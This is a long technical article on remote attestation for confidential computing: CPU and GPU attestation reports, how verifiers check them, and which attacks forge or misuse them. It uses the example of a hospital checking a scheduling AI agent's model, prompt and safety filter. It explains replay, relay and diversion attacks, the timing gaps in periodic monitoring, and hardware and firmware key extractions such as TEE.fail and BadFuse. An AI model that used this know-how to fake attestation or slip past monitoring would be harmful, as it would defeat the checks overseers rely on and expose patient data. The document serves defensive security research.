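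The certificate chain has three levels. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and the family's key signs a certificate for one chip running one set of firmware versions. That set has four version numbers on older chips and five on newer ones, because several pieces of firmware and the processor's microcode can each have flaws. Cloud providers that don't want to reveal which chip a customer is using can load another kind of key, whose AMD certificate omits the chip's identifier.

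The report lists the firmware version now running separately from the version used to derive the signing key. The two can differ for a while after an update, until AMD's server has the new certificates ready. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to set a minimum for the version used to derive the key. A verifier that checks only the signature would accept a valid report from the flawed version 7.

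The arrangement also fails if the fused secrets leak, and researchers have extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips.

### What the GPU adds to the report

A large model runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which lie outside the CPU's protected memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model and its data must be unencrypted in the GPU's own memory while it works on them. They also have to cross the PCIe connection between the CPU and the GPU, which the cloud operator could monitor. With its Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA added a confidential mode that encrypts traffic on this connection and blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory.

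NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced the system together from patents, open-source drivers and experiments with an H100 GPU. Attestation works roughly as follows:

1. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory and certifies it.
2. When the GPU starts, unchangeable code runs first. The GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to create an attestation key, and its identity key signs a certificate for it.
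3. A verifier inside the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root. It substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, in case somebody has tampered with the driver that supplied it, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurement records and the versions of its firmware and driver. As *EnclaveX* describes, the report also includes the verifier's nonce.
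5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its key and decides which measurements are correct. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that the scheme is limited to NVIDIA's data-centre products. A gate that requires it would therefore exclude agents running on consumer graphics cards.

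The hospital would need reports from both processors. The CPU's quote covers the software in the virtual machine, but that software, even if approved, might be sending patient notes to a GPU running in its ordinary mode, where the host's administrators can read the memory. The GPU's report would rule that out, but it covers the GPU's firmware and settings, not the program that sends it work. On its own, the report would be just as valid if the GPU were running an unapproved model.

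The GPU's report also depends on the CPU's for a more basic reason. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's confidential mode can't operate without a confidential virtual machine. That machine configures the GPU, shares the encryption keys with it and holds the data before sending it to the GPU. Whoever controls the virtual machine can get a genuine report from an uncompromised GPU and still read all the data. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, therefore treats the CPU as the trust anchor and includes the GPU's evidence in one report for the whole server.

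The CPU's and GPU's reports might come from two different servers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) addresses this by putting the GPU's report and details of the server in the TDX quote's user-data field, so that the CPU's signature covers both. The field holds only 64 bytes, so it presumably contains a hash of them. The verifier still relies on the software in the virtual machine to collect the report from the GPU it is actually using, which is another reason to check the CPU's measurements first.

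NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to running confidential workloads on a cluster, describes how a program gets a secret, such as the key to an encrypted model. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the CPU and GPU, and a remote verifier checks it before releasing the secret. According to the guide, customers who don't need secrets can run these workloads without attestation. A company can therefore truthfully advertise confidential GPUs even if nobody has ever checked a report from them.

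The connection between the CPU and the GPU can leak information even when both of their reports pass verification. Gu and colleagues intercepted the commands sent between the two and found that the contents were encrypted but most of the metadata wasn't. An attacker on the host could see when commands were sent, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The researchers also scanned the 16-megabyte range through which the host normally reaches the GPU's control registers. Confidential mode hid nearly all of it, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and the researchers couldn't determine what some of them were for. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

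### The cost in speed

Large models often run on several GPUs. The H100 does not protect traffic between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection, so a secure system has to send that traffic through the host. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink traffic and the GPU's memory.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much this protection slows workloads. They ran each workload with protection on and off on one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, keeping the disks and GPUs the same. Both work for Confidential.ai, which benefits if the slowdown looks small, but they published the bad results along with the good ones. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and the slowdown is lost throughput for models answering requests and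 extra time per step for training.

| Workload | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 8 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| The same workload | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 with only 256 tokens out | 8 | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B on standard serving software | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B on patched software, 1 to 32 requests at once | 1 | None beyond noise |
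| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 8 | 13% |
| Training the same model, 8-bit | 8 | 24% |
| Training a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only part of its network for each token | 8 | 11% |

Encryption slows communication with the GPU but hardly affects the GPU's own calculations. Part of the slowdown is a fixed delay on every command. Sending the GPU one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which added 2.28 milliseconds per step and cut output from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179. Bundling many commands into one removes most of this delay.

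With the standard software for Qwen3-8B, the GPU normally starts its next step while the previous token is still being copied back to the CPU. Under protection, it also had to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker so that it could overlap with the GPU's next step again.

Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink, which reduced bandwidth by about 10 per cent when GPUs combined their results. This is why the same model lost less performance on four GPUs than on eight. It also explains the result for short answers, because most of the encrypted traffic occurs while the model processes its input, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

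The paper's main figure for answering requests is a loss of 1 to 3 per cent, but the hospital's agent might lose more. A scheduling agent reads patient histories and free slots, then writes a short instruction to a booking tool. This workload is closer to the 256-token test than to the 2,048-token one. Even with the patched software, one test with long inputs and outputs on a single GPU showed a 6.5 per cent loss.

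Protection could slow startup more than it slows running. In one comparison, it cut the speed of copying data from CPU to GPU from 51.6 gigabytes a second to 3.5, though other tests in the same paper reached about 10. This hardly matters once the weights are in the GPU's memory, but it slows every reload. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long it takes to start a confidential virtual machine or to complete attestation.

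## How a report is checked, and how a genuine report is misused

When the scheduling agent's quote reaches the hospital, the verifier first works out who signed it and only then looks at the contents, because anyone can copy an approved hash. The checks run roughly in this order:

1. The verifier checks the quote's signature, then follows the certificate chain from the attestation key to a maker's root key that it already stores.
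2. It checks that no issuer has revoked a certificate in the chain.
3. It compares the firmware versions with the lowest ones it accepts, and rejects a machine that allows debugging.
4. It checks that the quote is fresh, usually by looking for the nonce it sent.
5. It compares the measurements with the reference values. If there is an event log, it first recomputes the registers from the log.
6. It applies its policy, which may combine several results. The hospital might accept an older model version only with the newest safety filter.
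7. It signs a verdict.

An attacker who has stolen a genuine attestation key can pass all of these checks until the maker revokes its certificate.

The chain in the first step may involve more than the chip maker. A cloud provider can check the hardware's report and give the hospital a signed token confirming that the report is valid, and some hardware makers run services that do the same. The hospital then has to trust whoever runs the service as well as the chip. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) calls for every deployment to disclose which of these arrangements it uses. The paper is a public review draft from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary.

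Before it can check anything, the verifier has to parse a file that an attacker may have written. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a weak point in current verifiers. Each kind of hardware has its own format, and cloud providers add their own wrappers. Trustee, an open-source verifier, has to treat Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as four platforms because their evidence looks different on Microsoft's Azure cloud than on a bare server. The parsing code often relies on large C and C++ libraries, where mishandling a certificate can let an attacker run code on the verifier. A bug in the code for one platform could therefore compromise the verdicts for all of them.

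In TrustMee, the attester supplies or names the parsing code, and the verifier runs it in a sandbox. An attester could send code that approves everything, so the verifier hashes the code and checks the hash against its policy. The sandbox added less than 3 milliseconds for AMD evidence when the verifier's own machine handled the cryptography.

### Who keeps the reference values current

Every firmware patch, new kernel and new model version changes a hash. If the hospital hasn't added the new hash to its list, the verifier rejects an agent that has just installed a security fix. The hospital also has to remove old hashes, or the verifier will keep admitting versions with known flaws.

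Birkholz and colleagues expect a manufacturer to typically supply the reference values, but an AI agent has several suppliers. The hospital might need values from the chip maker, the operating system's publisher, the model's developer and the scheduling company, each with its own release schedule.

Spina and colleagues worry about an insider with valid deployment credentials who installs altered software and also approves it, so they split the list in two. The platform's vendor supplies the values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring programs, which the customer renting the machine can't override. The customer supplies the values for its own applications. In the hospital's case, the customer is the scheduling company, which could approve any system prompt it liked. A hospital that cares about the prompt therefore needs to keep its own value for it.

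### Two routes for the verdict

A passport verdict, which the agent carries to the records service, can be out of date by the time the service reads it. Suppose the agent gets a verdict at 9:00 that is valid for an hour. Its operator removes the safety filter at 9:05, and the agent requests access at 9:50. The service admits it on a verdict that has been wrong for 45 minutes. With a background check, the service would have sent new evidence to the verifier at 9:50, and the verifier could have detected the missing filter if the machine had measured the change.

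But the agent can show one passport verdict to several hospitals, even while the verifier is offline. Either way, the records service needs to trust only the verifier's key, not every chip maker's key.

A relying party can limit how long it relies on a passport. Birkholz and colleagues suggest checking the verdict's age at each operation, not just at login. If the hospital's limit is ten minutes, the agent would need a new verdict before it could book anything at 9:11. Spina and colleagues go further and require that a failed check cancel every earlier verdict on that machine, even if it has not expired. This helps only if the hospital learns of the failure.

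### Replaying an old quote

The scheduling company could carry out a replay attack by starting the approved agent on Monday, saving its quote, switching to a cheaper model on Tuesday and continuing to send Monday's quote. The signature would still be valid and every measurement would match.

A nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old quote, because Monday's quote can't contain a random number that the verifier chose on Tuesday. The verifier has to remember the nonces it has sent, and a check may need an extra exchange of messages.

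Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives. In the first, the attester signs a timestamp along with its claims, which requires clocks that both sides trust. Many TEEs can't rely on their clock because the only one they can read is outside their protected area. In the second, a distributor periodically broadcasts a label, called an epoch ID, to attesters and verifiers. The attester includes the newest label, and the verifier accepts only the last few. This suits large networks because the verifier stores only a few labels, no matter how many machines it checks. However, an attacker who can delay the broadcasts can make a verifier accept old evidence as new, even if dropped or reordered labels are detected.

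A nonce shows when the machine signed its claims, but not when it measured them. A register may hold a hash from a boot three weeks ago, and a quote signed a second ago will include it. If the attester also reports how long before signing it took a measurement, the verifier can put an upper limit on the measurement's age:

age ≤ (time of verdict − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement)

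Suppose the verdict comes 3 seconds after the nonce, and the attester reports that it measured the safety filter 40 minutes before signing. The measurement is then at most 40 minutes and 3 seconds old. The verifier times the 3 seconds itself but has to trust the attester for the 40 minutes.

### Four cases on an emulated TPM

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tested the freshness and measurement checks on an attestation quote tied to a signed record of an agent's action. The agent's own software writes the record, so a company that had secretly replaced the model could still produce a correctly signed record.

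Sokolov emulated a TPM in software on an ordinary workstation. A simulated boot extended four registers, one of which held a placeholder for the model's hash. Sokolov then hashed the action's outcome, combined the hash with a fresh nonce and had the emulated TPM include the result in a signed quote. A small program acted as the verifier.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approved state and fresh nonce | Attested | The signature was valid and the registers matched |
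| Different model measurement | Contested | The signature was valid, but the registers didn't match |
| First quote sent again after a new nonce | Expired | The freshness check failed |
| Different outcome presented with the first quote | Rejected | The quote didn't cover the new outcome |

Sokolov considers the second case the most important because the agent's record would look properly authorised even though the measurements contradicted the operator's claim about the model.

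All four verdicts came out as designed, which is largely to be expected from a test this small. Sokolov states five caveats. The TPM was software, so the results don't support any claim about real hardware. The verifier was a stand-in that didn't check a chain of endorsements. The action record was synthetic. The match between Sokolov's verdict names and the terms in draft IETF standards is provisional. Each case also tested only one way to fail. In the second case, for instance, Sokolov changed the stand-in value and never hashed an actual model.

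The fourth case covers only an outcome that someone changes after the quote exists. A TPM will sign any hash that software gives it, so a program could record a false outcome from the start and get a valid quote for it. The verifier would have to detect such a program through its measurement. An auditor can't easily check the outcome by rerunning the model, because most models generate text partly at random. Sokolov notes that even with a recorded random seed, small differences in floating-point arithmetic can change the result.

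### Relaying another machine's quote

A fresh, correctly signed quote can still come from the wrong machine. Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg described the underlying trick in 2002 for login protocols, and Pasi Eronen extended it to the systems that controlled access to office networks in that decade. Salowey and Hanna explain it with four machines. DirtyEndpoint is an infected laptop trying to join a company's network. GoodServer is the company's real policy server. CleanEndpoint is a healthy laptop elsewhere, and BadServer is a decoy the attacker controls.

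CleanEndpoint connects to BadServer and accurately reports its posture. BadServer passes the messages to DirtyEndpoint, which sends them to GoodServer as its own. GoodServer then treats DirtyEndpoint as clean and lets it in.

The scheduling company could do this with two of its own servers, running the approved agent on one and a cheaper, unfiltered agent on the other. When the unfiltered agent requests access and receives the hospital's nonce, it forwards the nonce to the approved server and returns that server's quote. The quote passes the nonce check because a genuine machine has just signed the nonce. One approved server could supply quotes for hundreds of unapproved agents.

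The countermeasure is to make the quote depend on the connection that carries it. Salowey and Hanna consider two ways to do this for connections protected by Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. One is for the endpoints to include their identities in the posture exchange. This would do much to stop the attack, but it wouldn't tie the report to a particular connection, and there was no standard way to extract an identity from a TLS session.

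Salowey and Hanna prefer to include in the report a value that both ends compute from the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which they agree on keys. Each connection produces a different value. CleanEndpoint's report would contain the value for its connection to BadServer, and GoodServer would detect that this doesn't match the value for its own connection to DirtyEndpoint.

One version of this method also requires that neither end can choose the connection's secret alone. Otherwise, an attacker in the middle could give both connections the same secret, and the values would still match. Diffie-Hellman key exchange meets this requirement because each side contributes to the secret.

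### Attested TLS and its identity crisis

Attested TLS protocols combine TLS with remote attestation. They differ mainly in when the evidence arrives. In Intel's RA-TLS, the server creates the evidence before the handshake and reuses it. Sardar (2025) points out that a client therefore gets no fresh evidence for its own session. An IETF draft put the evidence inside the handshake and made it fresh. In a third approach, the evidence arrives after the handshake.

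Sardar, Moustafa and Aura's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026) analysed the first two protocols with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In ordinary TLS, the server presents a certificate for its long-term identity. Both attested protocols replaced that certificate with attestation evidence and signed the handshake with a short-lived key, so the client learned what software the server was running but not whose server it was.

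As a result, an attacker could divert a connection to any server running the same software in a TEE. If the hospital sent patient notes to the scheduling company's machine, the notes could end up on a stranger's machine even though every measurement matched. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE anywhere could break the security of all such connections, since an attacker could divert them to it. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, an earlier presentation by Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), reported that the eighth version of the IETF draft broke TLS's server authentication. The IETF and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, acknowledged the diversion attacks.

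Restoring the certificate fixes the diversion problem but does not stop relay attacks. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) starts from a repaired version of the protocol and tests seven ways of tying evidence to a handshake in progress. These use nonces, the server's public key, an early value derived from the handshake, or combinations of them. ProVerif found relay attacks on all seven.

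In TLS 1.3, both sides compute the keys for application data partly from the handshake messages, so attestation evidence carried in one of those messages can't contain a value that depends on the finished keys.

The result depends on a strong attacker who can learn the short-lived private key that the server's software uses for the connection, perhaps through a leak or a faulty random number generator. Spina and colleagues assume the opposite when they require evidence to include a commitment to the server's public key. They argue that only the holder of the matching private key can complete the handshake, which is true as long as that key stays inside the machine. They admit that the binding is only as strong as the key's protection and ask operators to disclose how they store the key.

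Sardar and Dubeyko's team first reported the problem to an affected vendor in October 2025. The public catalogue of software flaws listed it in March 2026 as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In July the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its implementation, and the IETF draft's authors withdrew it. By September, the company Privasys had moved to attestation after the handshake. According to Sardar and colleagues, Edgeless Systems' product Contrast and Meta's system for private AI processing were still vulnerable. Their assessment is from a working draft, though several vendors have published advisories confirming flaws in their products. In a talk on *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar says that an extensive review of Meta's system by the security firm Trail of Bits missed the relay attacks.

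In the researchers' alternative, the client and server complete an ordinary TLS handshake, and the client then sends an authentication request over the protected connection (Sardar, 2026). The server answers with its certificate, a signature and the evidence, which the client checks before sending anything sensitive. A successor to the withdrawn draft keeps evidence in the handshake and adds a later round. Sardar and colleagues think the later round might stop relay attacks, but if it does, they see no reason to keep the evidence in the handshake.

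*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* describes another approach, TLSLatch, which attests that the server's key share, its contribution to the connection's secret, originated inside the protected machine. The ordinary certificate separately proves the service's identity. Existing applications and TLS libraries don't need to change.

These formal models cover a server that attests to a client. The agent at the hospital's gate is usually the client, and the researchers make no claims about clients that attest to servers. Salowey and Hanna's example shows that a client can relay evidence too.

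Load balancers and web firewalls can also break the link. Many of them end the TLS connection and open a new one to the server behind them, so the client receives that device's key instead of the TEE's. Spina and colleagues expect this to affect most real deployments and recommend equipment that forwards the encrypted traffic without decrypting it. An operator who can't use such equipment can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first, or attest the load balancer or firewall as well.

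### Changes after the check

Even when a quote is tied to the right connection, the machine may change after the check. How long such a change goes unnoticed depends on how often the verifier repeats the check.

Suppose the verifier checks the agent every *T* minutes and someone swaps the safety filter at a random moment. If the swap comes *u* minutes after a check, the next check catches it *T* − *u* minutes later. Since *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *T*, the average undetected period is

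(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (*T* − *u*) d*u* = *T*/2

With a check every ten minutes, the altered agent runs for five minutes on average before the verifier detects the change. If it reads one patient record every two seconds, it reads 150 records in that time. A check every minute reduces that to 15.

The average holds only if the swap happens at a random moment. An operator who knows the schedule can make the swap just after a check and go undetected for almost the full *T* minutes. An operator who also restores the old filter before the next check may never be detected. If a swap lasts 6 seconds, begins at a random moment and leaves no trace, a check every 60 seconds has a 10 per cent chance of catching it. With a TPM register, a later check can still detect a swap of anything the machine measures as it loads, because restoring the old version doesn't remove the new one's hash from the register.

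The calculation also holds only if the swap changes a component that the machine measures. If the machine never measures the filter, the altered agent can run indefinitely, however short *T* is.

An attacker might instead stop the reports. Spina and colleagues recommend treating a machine as failed once it has been silent for twice the reporting interval, *T*. If the attacker takes over at a random moment and blocks every later report, and the verifier counts from the last good one, the average time from takeover to being marked as failed is 2*T* − *T*/2, or 1.5*T*. With reports every minute, the attacker has 90 seconds on average, compared with 30 if the next report reveals the change.

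TLS can undermine this schedule because a client that reconnects can resume the earlier session with a shortened handshake, and may then rely on evidence from the original handshake. Spina and colleagues suggest disabling resumption, limiting it to one reporting interval, or making the client ask for the current status first. They also want servers to refuse data sent before the handshake is complete, since an attacker can record such data and replay it to another machine.

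### What MITRE's draft requires for AI workloads

Spina and colleagues sort evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the hardware and firmware, the image layer covers the software and files that the machine loads, and the runtime layer covers what the machine does afterwards. They recommend collecting runtime evidence every 60 seconds by default. Each layer passes or fails, and a failure in any layer ends the machine's access. The runtime layer can also raise an alert without ending access.

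For AI systems they add these controls:

- The machine checks the model's weights for changes as it decrypts them. Hashing files of 100 gigabytes or more at every start would take too long.
- The model's publisher signs a list of the weights and the files that go with them.
- A signed list names the databases and document collections from which the model may retrieve text, and the monitor flags connections to any others.
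- The machine hashes the system prompt, filter rules and safety policies when it loads them. The draft recommends keeping these in separate files, because a filter written into the application's code has no hash of its own.
- A monitor compares the serving software's system calls and network connections with an expected profile.
- An outside service may report statistical drift in the model's answers, though the draft leaves the format of that evidence to a later version.

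This matches the hospital's case much more closely than a list of antivirus versions does. It would cover the model, the prompt and the filter. No control specifically covers the agent's list of tools, so that list would have to count as an ordinary configuration file or as part of the application.

The 60-second checks protect some of these items less than the interval suggests. The machine checks the weights and filter rules when it loads them, while the runtime checks look mainly at the kernel, running programs and network connections. A change to weights already in the GPU's memory could therefore go unnoticed until the next restart. Spina and colleagues also warn that measurement may miss Python code that a program downloads or generates while running, and much AI software uses Python. They consider prompt injection beyond what infrastructure attestation can address.

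Checking gigabytes of memory every minute produces too much data to send elsewhere, so the draft puts the program that appraises the evidence inside the TEE or right beside it. Only signed verdicts leave the machine, which also keeps the scheduling company's raw data private. But the hospital then depends on the TEE to protect the appraiser from the software it appraises. A separate program publishes the verdicts and might suppress a bad one or resend an old one, so each verdict carries a number that must increase. Spina and colleagues would also copy the verdicts to a public log that nobody can rewrite, so that anyone could spot a mismatch with what the hospital received.

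## Forged reports from stolen signing keys

Most of a verifier's checks concern the contents of a quote, and whoever holds the attestation key can write those contents. A forger can insert the approved hashes, the hospital's nonce and the value that ties the quote to the current connection, so the quote also passes the checks for freshness and relaying. Unlike a relay attack, this forgery doesn't require a machine that runs the approved agent.

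Researchers who extracted signing keys from Intel's SGX said the keys allow "any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code in the open and looking at the data (The Hacker News, 2025).

The forger can also choose which machine to steal from. A verifier that trusts Intel's root key accepts quotes from every genuine Intel server of an approved kind, including one that the scheduling company bought second-hand and opened up on a workbench. If a gate accepts *n* kinds of platform, and *c*ᵢ is the cost of extracting a key from kind *i*, then

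cost of forging = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

Suppose the hospital accepts three platforms, and extracting a signing key costs $500,000 on the first, $80,000 on the second and $1,000 on the third. An attacker can then forge a report for $1,000. Accepting a fourth, very secure platform doesn't change that, but dropping the one that costs $1,000 to attack raises the cost to $80,000. The attacker pays only once, because a single key can sign reports for hundreds of agents until the maker revokes its certificate.

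In autumn 2025, researchers tapped a server's memory for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, and for years people who relied on TEEs could argue that $1,000 was far too low an estimate. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that operators often dismissed physical attacks as possible only in a controlled laboratory with expensive equipment.

### Why encrypted memory still leaks

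A server processor with a TEE encrypts what it writes to main memory, so someone who taps the wires between the two sees only ciphertext. But the encryption in current server TEEs is deterministic:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

With the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program in a TEE stores each patient's answer to a yes-or-no question at the same address, overwriting the previous answer. An observer on the wires sees the encrypted values 9c41, 9c41, 07be, 9c41. The observer doesn't have the key but can tell that the first, second and fourth patients gave the same answer. If the observer also knows that the first patient said yes, they can work out the other three answers.

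Signing software often processes a key a few bits at a time. Each piece has only a few possible values, so repeated ciphertexts can reveal a lot about the key, even though a 256-bit key has far too many possible values to guess. Programmers usually protect keys from eavesdroppers with constant-time code, which takes the same time whatever the key is. *Obelix* (2025), a paper on shielding programs in TEEs, describes such code as particularly vulnerable to this kind of leak.

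The remedy is to mix a fresh number into every write, so that the same data looks different each time. Intel's original SGX for PCs did this, but the processor has to keep track of every number. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this protection on servers to raise encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. If every 64-byte block needed its own 8-byte number, a terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes of numbers, and those would need protection too. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that Intel discontinued the PC version partly for performance reasons. Sakurai also considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

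On AMD's earlier server chips, the hypervisor could read the ciphertext, so an observer who controlled the hypervisor didn't need to tap the wires. AMD's Zen 5 chips can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone with a probe on the memory.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

The three 2025 attacks all use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

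| Attack | Target | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 | About $50 | Access to secrets in protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel's certification key for the machine, and secrets inside an AMD virtual machine |

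WireTap exploits repeated ciphertext in encrypted memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the attack's interposer from second-hand electronics. The interposer reads memory traffic without altering it. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) says the team recovered the quoting enclave's signing key.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the team extracted the key in less than 45 minutes and that Intel's verification library accepted the quotes they forged with it. The team demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. One was the test network of Secret, which runs programs on encrypted data. The team joined it with a forged quote and received its consensus seed, a secret that the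 network gives only to machines that pass attestation.

Battering RAM exploits weak memory integrity protection. Its interposer maps several memory addresses to the same physical location, which lets an attacker reach data that the processor is supposed to isolate. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that an earlier attack did this with a memory module that misreported its size. A check at start-up can catch that, but Battering RAM changes the mapping only once the machine is running, so it passes the check.

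TEE.fail, from the same group as WireTap, extended the attack to newer machines. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts, and recorded the digital signals with an outdated logic analyser. The attack also took a good deal of skilled work, because they had to work out how the processor spreads data over its memory modules and modify the operating system. But other attackers won't have to repeat all of that research, and according to the Ritual employee's post, an extraction takes about 15 minutes.

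Chuang and colleagues took a key that does more damage when stolen than a quoting enclave's key. On each Intel server, another Intel enclave holds this Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign that machine's SGX and TDX quotes. With it, they could certify signing keys of their own and then sign any SGX or TDX report. They took it from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its highest level of trust, so the attack didn't depend on missing patches. According to the Ritual employee's post, a forged TDX quote with nonsensical measurements also passed at that level.

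### GPU work outside the protected machine

Because a GPU's attestation depends on the CPU's, a forged CPU report can undermine both. Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications inside TDX, and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a large language model, then passed NVIDIA's confidential computing checks while their work ran without TEE protection.

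Putting the GPU's report in the TDX quote's user-data field doesn't help here, because the forger fills in that field. The hospital could receive a report showing a protected CPU, a protected GPU and an approved model while the scheduling company ran any model it chose and kept patient notes in ordinary memory that it could read.

The team also attacked BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars each month. A dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Flashbots, one of the companies behind BuilderNet, replied that it had already planned for such attacks and that they didn't compromise any production system. The team used a non-production copy for the demonstration, so the two accounts are compatible.

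A further attack on Secret showed that protecting the attestation keys wouldn't be enough. Every validator, a machine that helps run the network, holds the same master key in an enclave. Chuang and colleagues could have forged a quote to get this key, but they instead read one node's private key from memory and used it to obtain the master key.

The Ritual employee's post distinguishes between running a calculation and keeping a secret. Extra operators make a calculation more reliable, because one honest operator can expose a wrong answer, but they make a secret less safe, because any operator who holds it can leak it. If each of ten operators independently has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that all ten are dishonest is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The chance that at least one is dishonest, and so might leak the secret, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

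On AMD's Zen 5 chips, the team extracted a signing key from ordinary encryption software running inside a confidential virtual machine. This breaks the virtual machine's confidentiality but doesn't produce a forged AMD attestation report. Sakurai names SGX and TDX as platforms that keep the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it. AMD handles its attestation key in a separate secure processor.

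### Software that recovers AMD's root secret

Shen and Qin reached AMD's attestation keys without opening the server. They attacked EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

AMD's protection against old firmware rests on a chain of hashes. Each chip has a root seed in its fuses, and in simplified form the seeds for different firmware versions are

*s*₂₅₅ = root seed, and *s*ᵥ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵥ)

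where *v* is the version number. Anyone who steals *s*₇ can compute *s*₆ and everything below it, but not *s*₈. The root seed is the top of the chain, so its holder can compute the key for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released.

The attack has two parts, which Shen and Qin call MilanLaunchy and BadFuse. MilanLaunchy uses a flaw in how the chip's permanent start-up code handles encrypted firmware to run their own code on the secure processor. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. BadFuse targets the fuses that hold the root seed. AMD blocks software from reading the seed but doesn't stop it from writing to those fuses, which was enough for Shen and Qin to work out the seed.

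The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to install older firmware, and SEV-SNP is designed to protect against attackers who have both. Other researchers had extracted the same kind of secret from AMD chips by disturbing their supply voltage, but that usually requires opening the case. A cloud administrator could carry out the new attack remotely, so AMD can't exclude it as a physical attack.

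AMD's security brief *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (12 May 2026) lists the EPYC 7003 series, its embedded version and the Threadripper PRO 59x5WX series as affected. The Threadripper chips share the faulty start-up code but have no version-bound keys to steal. Shen and Qin list AMD's Zen 1, Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs as not vulnerable to MilanLaunchy.

AMD calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and says the attack isn't possible on modern firmware. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability already disclosed.

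The flaw in this reply is that the operator chooses the firmware. Milan's start-up code is fixed in the silicon and accepts old bootloaders, so a dishonest operator can reinstall the vulnerable version at any time. The 2021 fix left this possible but raised the version number, so that an attacker on the old firmware would get only the old version's key, which a careful verifier rejects. Shen and Qin consider that fix effective against MilanLaunchy alone. BadFuse defeats it because the attacker obtains the root seed and can then sign as the newest version.

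Raising the minimum firmware version therefore doesn't protect the hospital from someone who has a Milan chip's root seed. Updating the server doesn't help either, because the seed in the fuses stays the same. A server could run the latest firmware and still be unsafe because a previous owner extracted its seed last year, and the hospital couldn't tell from the server's reports.

Shen and Qin suggest write-protecting the fuses and deriving the keys differently, but these are mainly changes for future chips. For now, a cautious verifier could refuse all Milan processors or accept only those whose history it trusts. Keys that AMD issues to cloud providers can replace a chip's own signing key, but they may not solve the problem. The chip uses its own key to receive them securely, so they depend on the same root seed.

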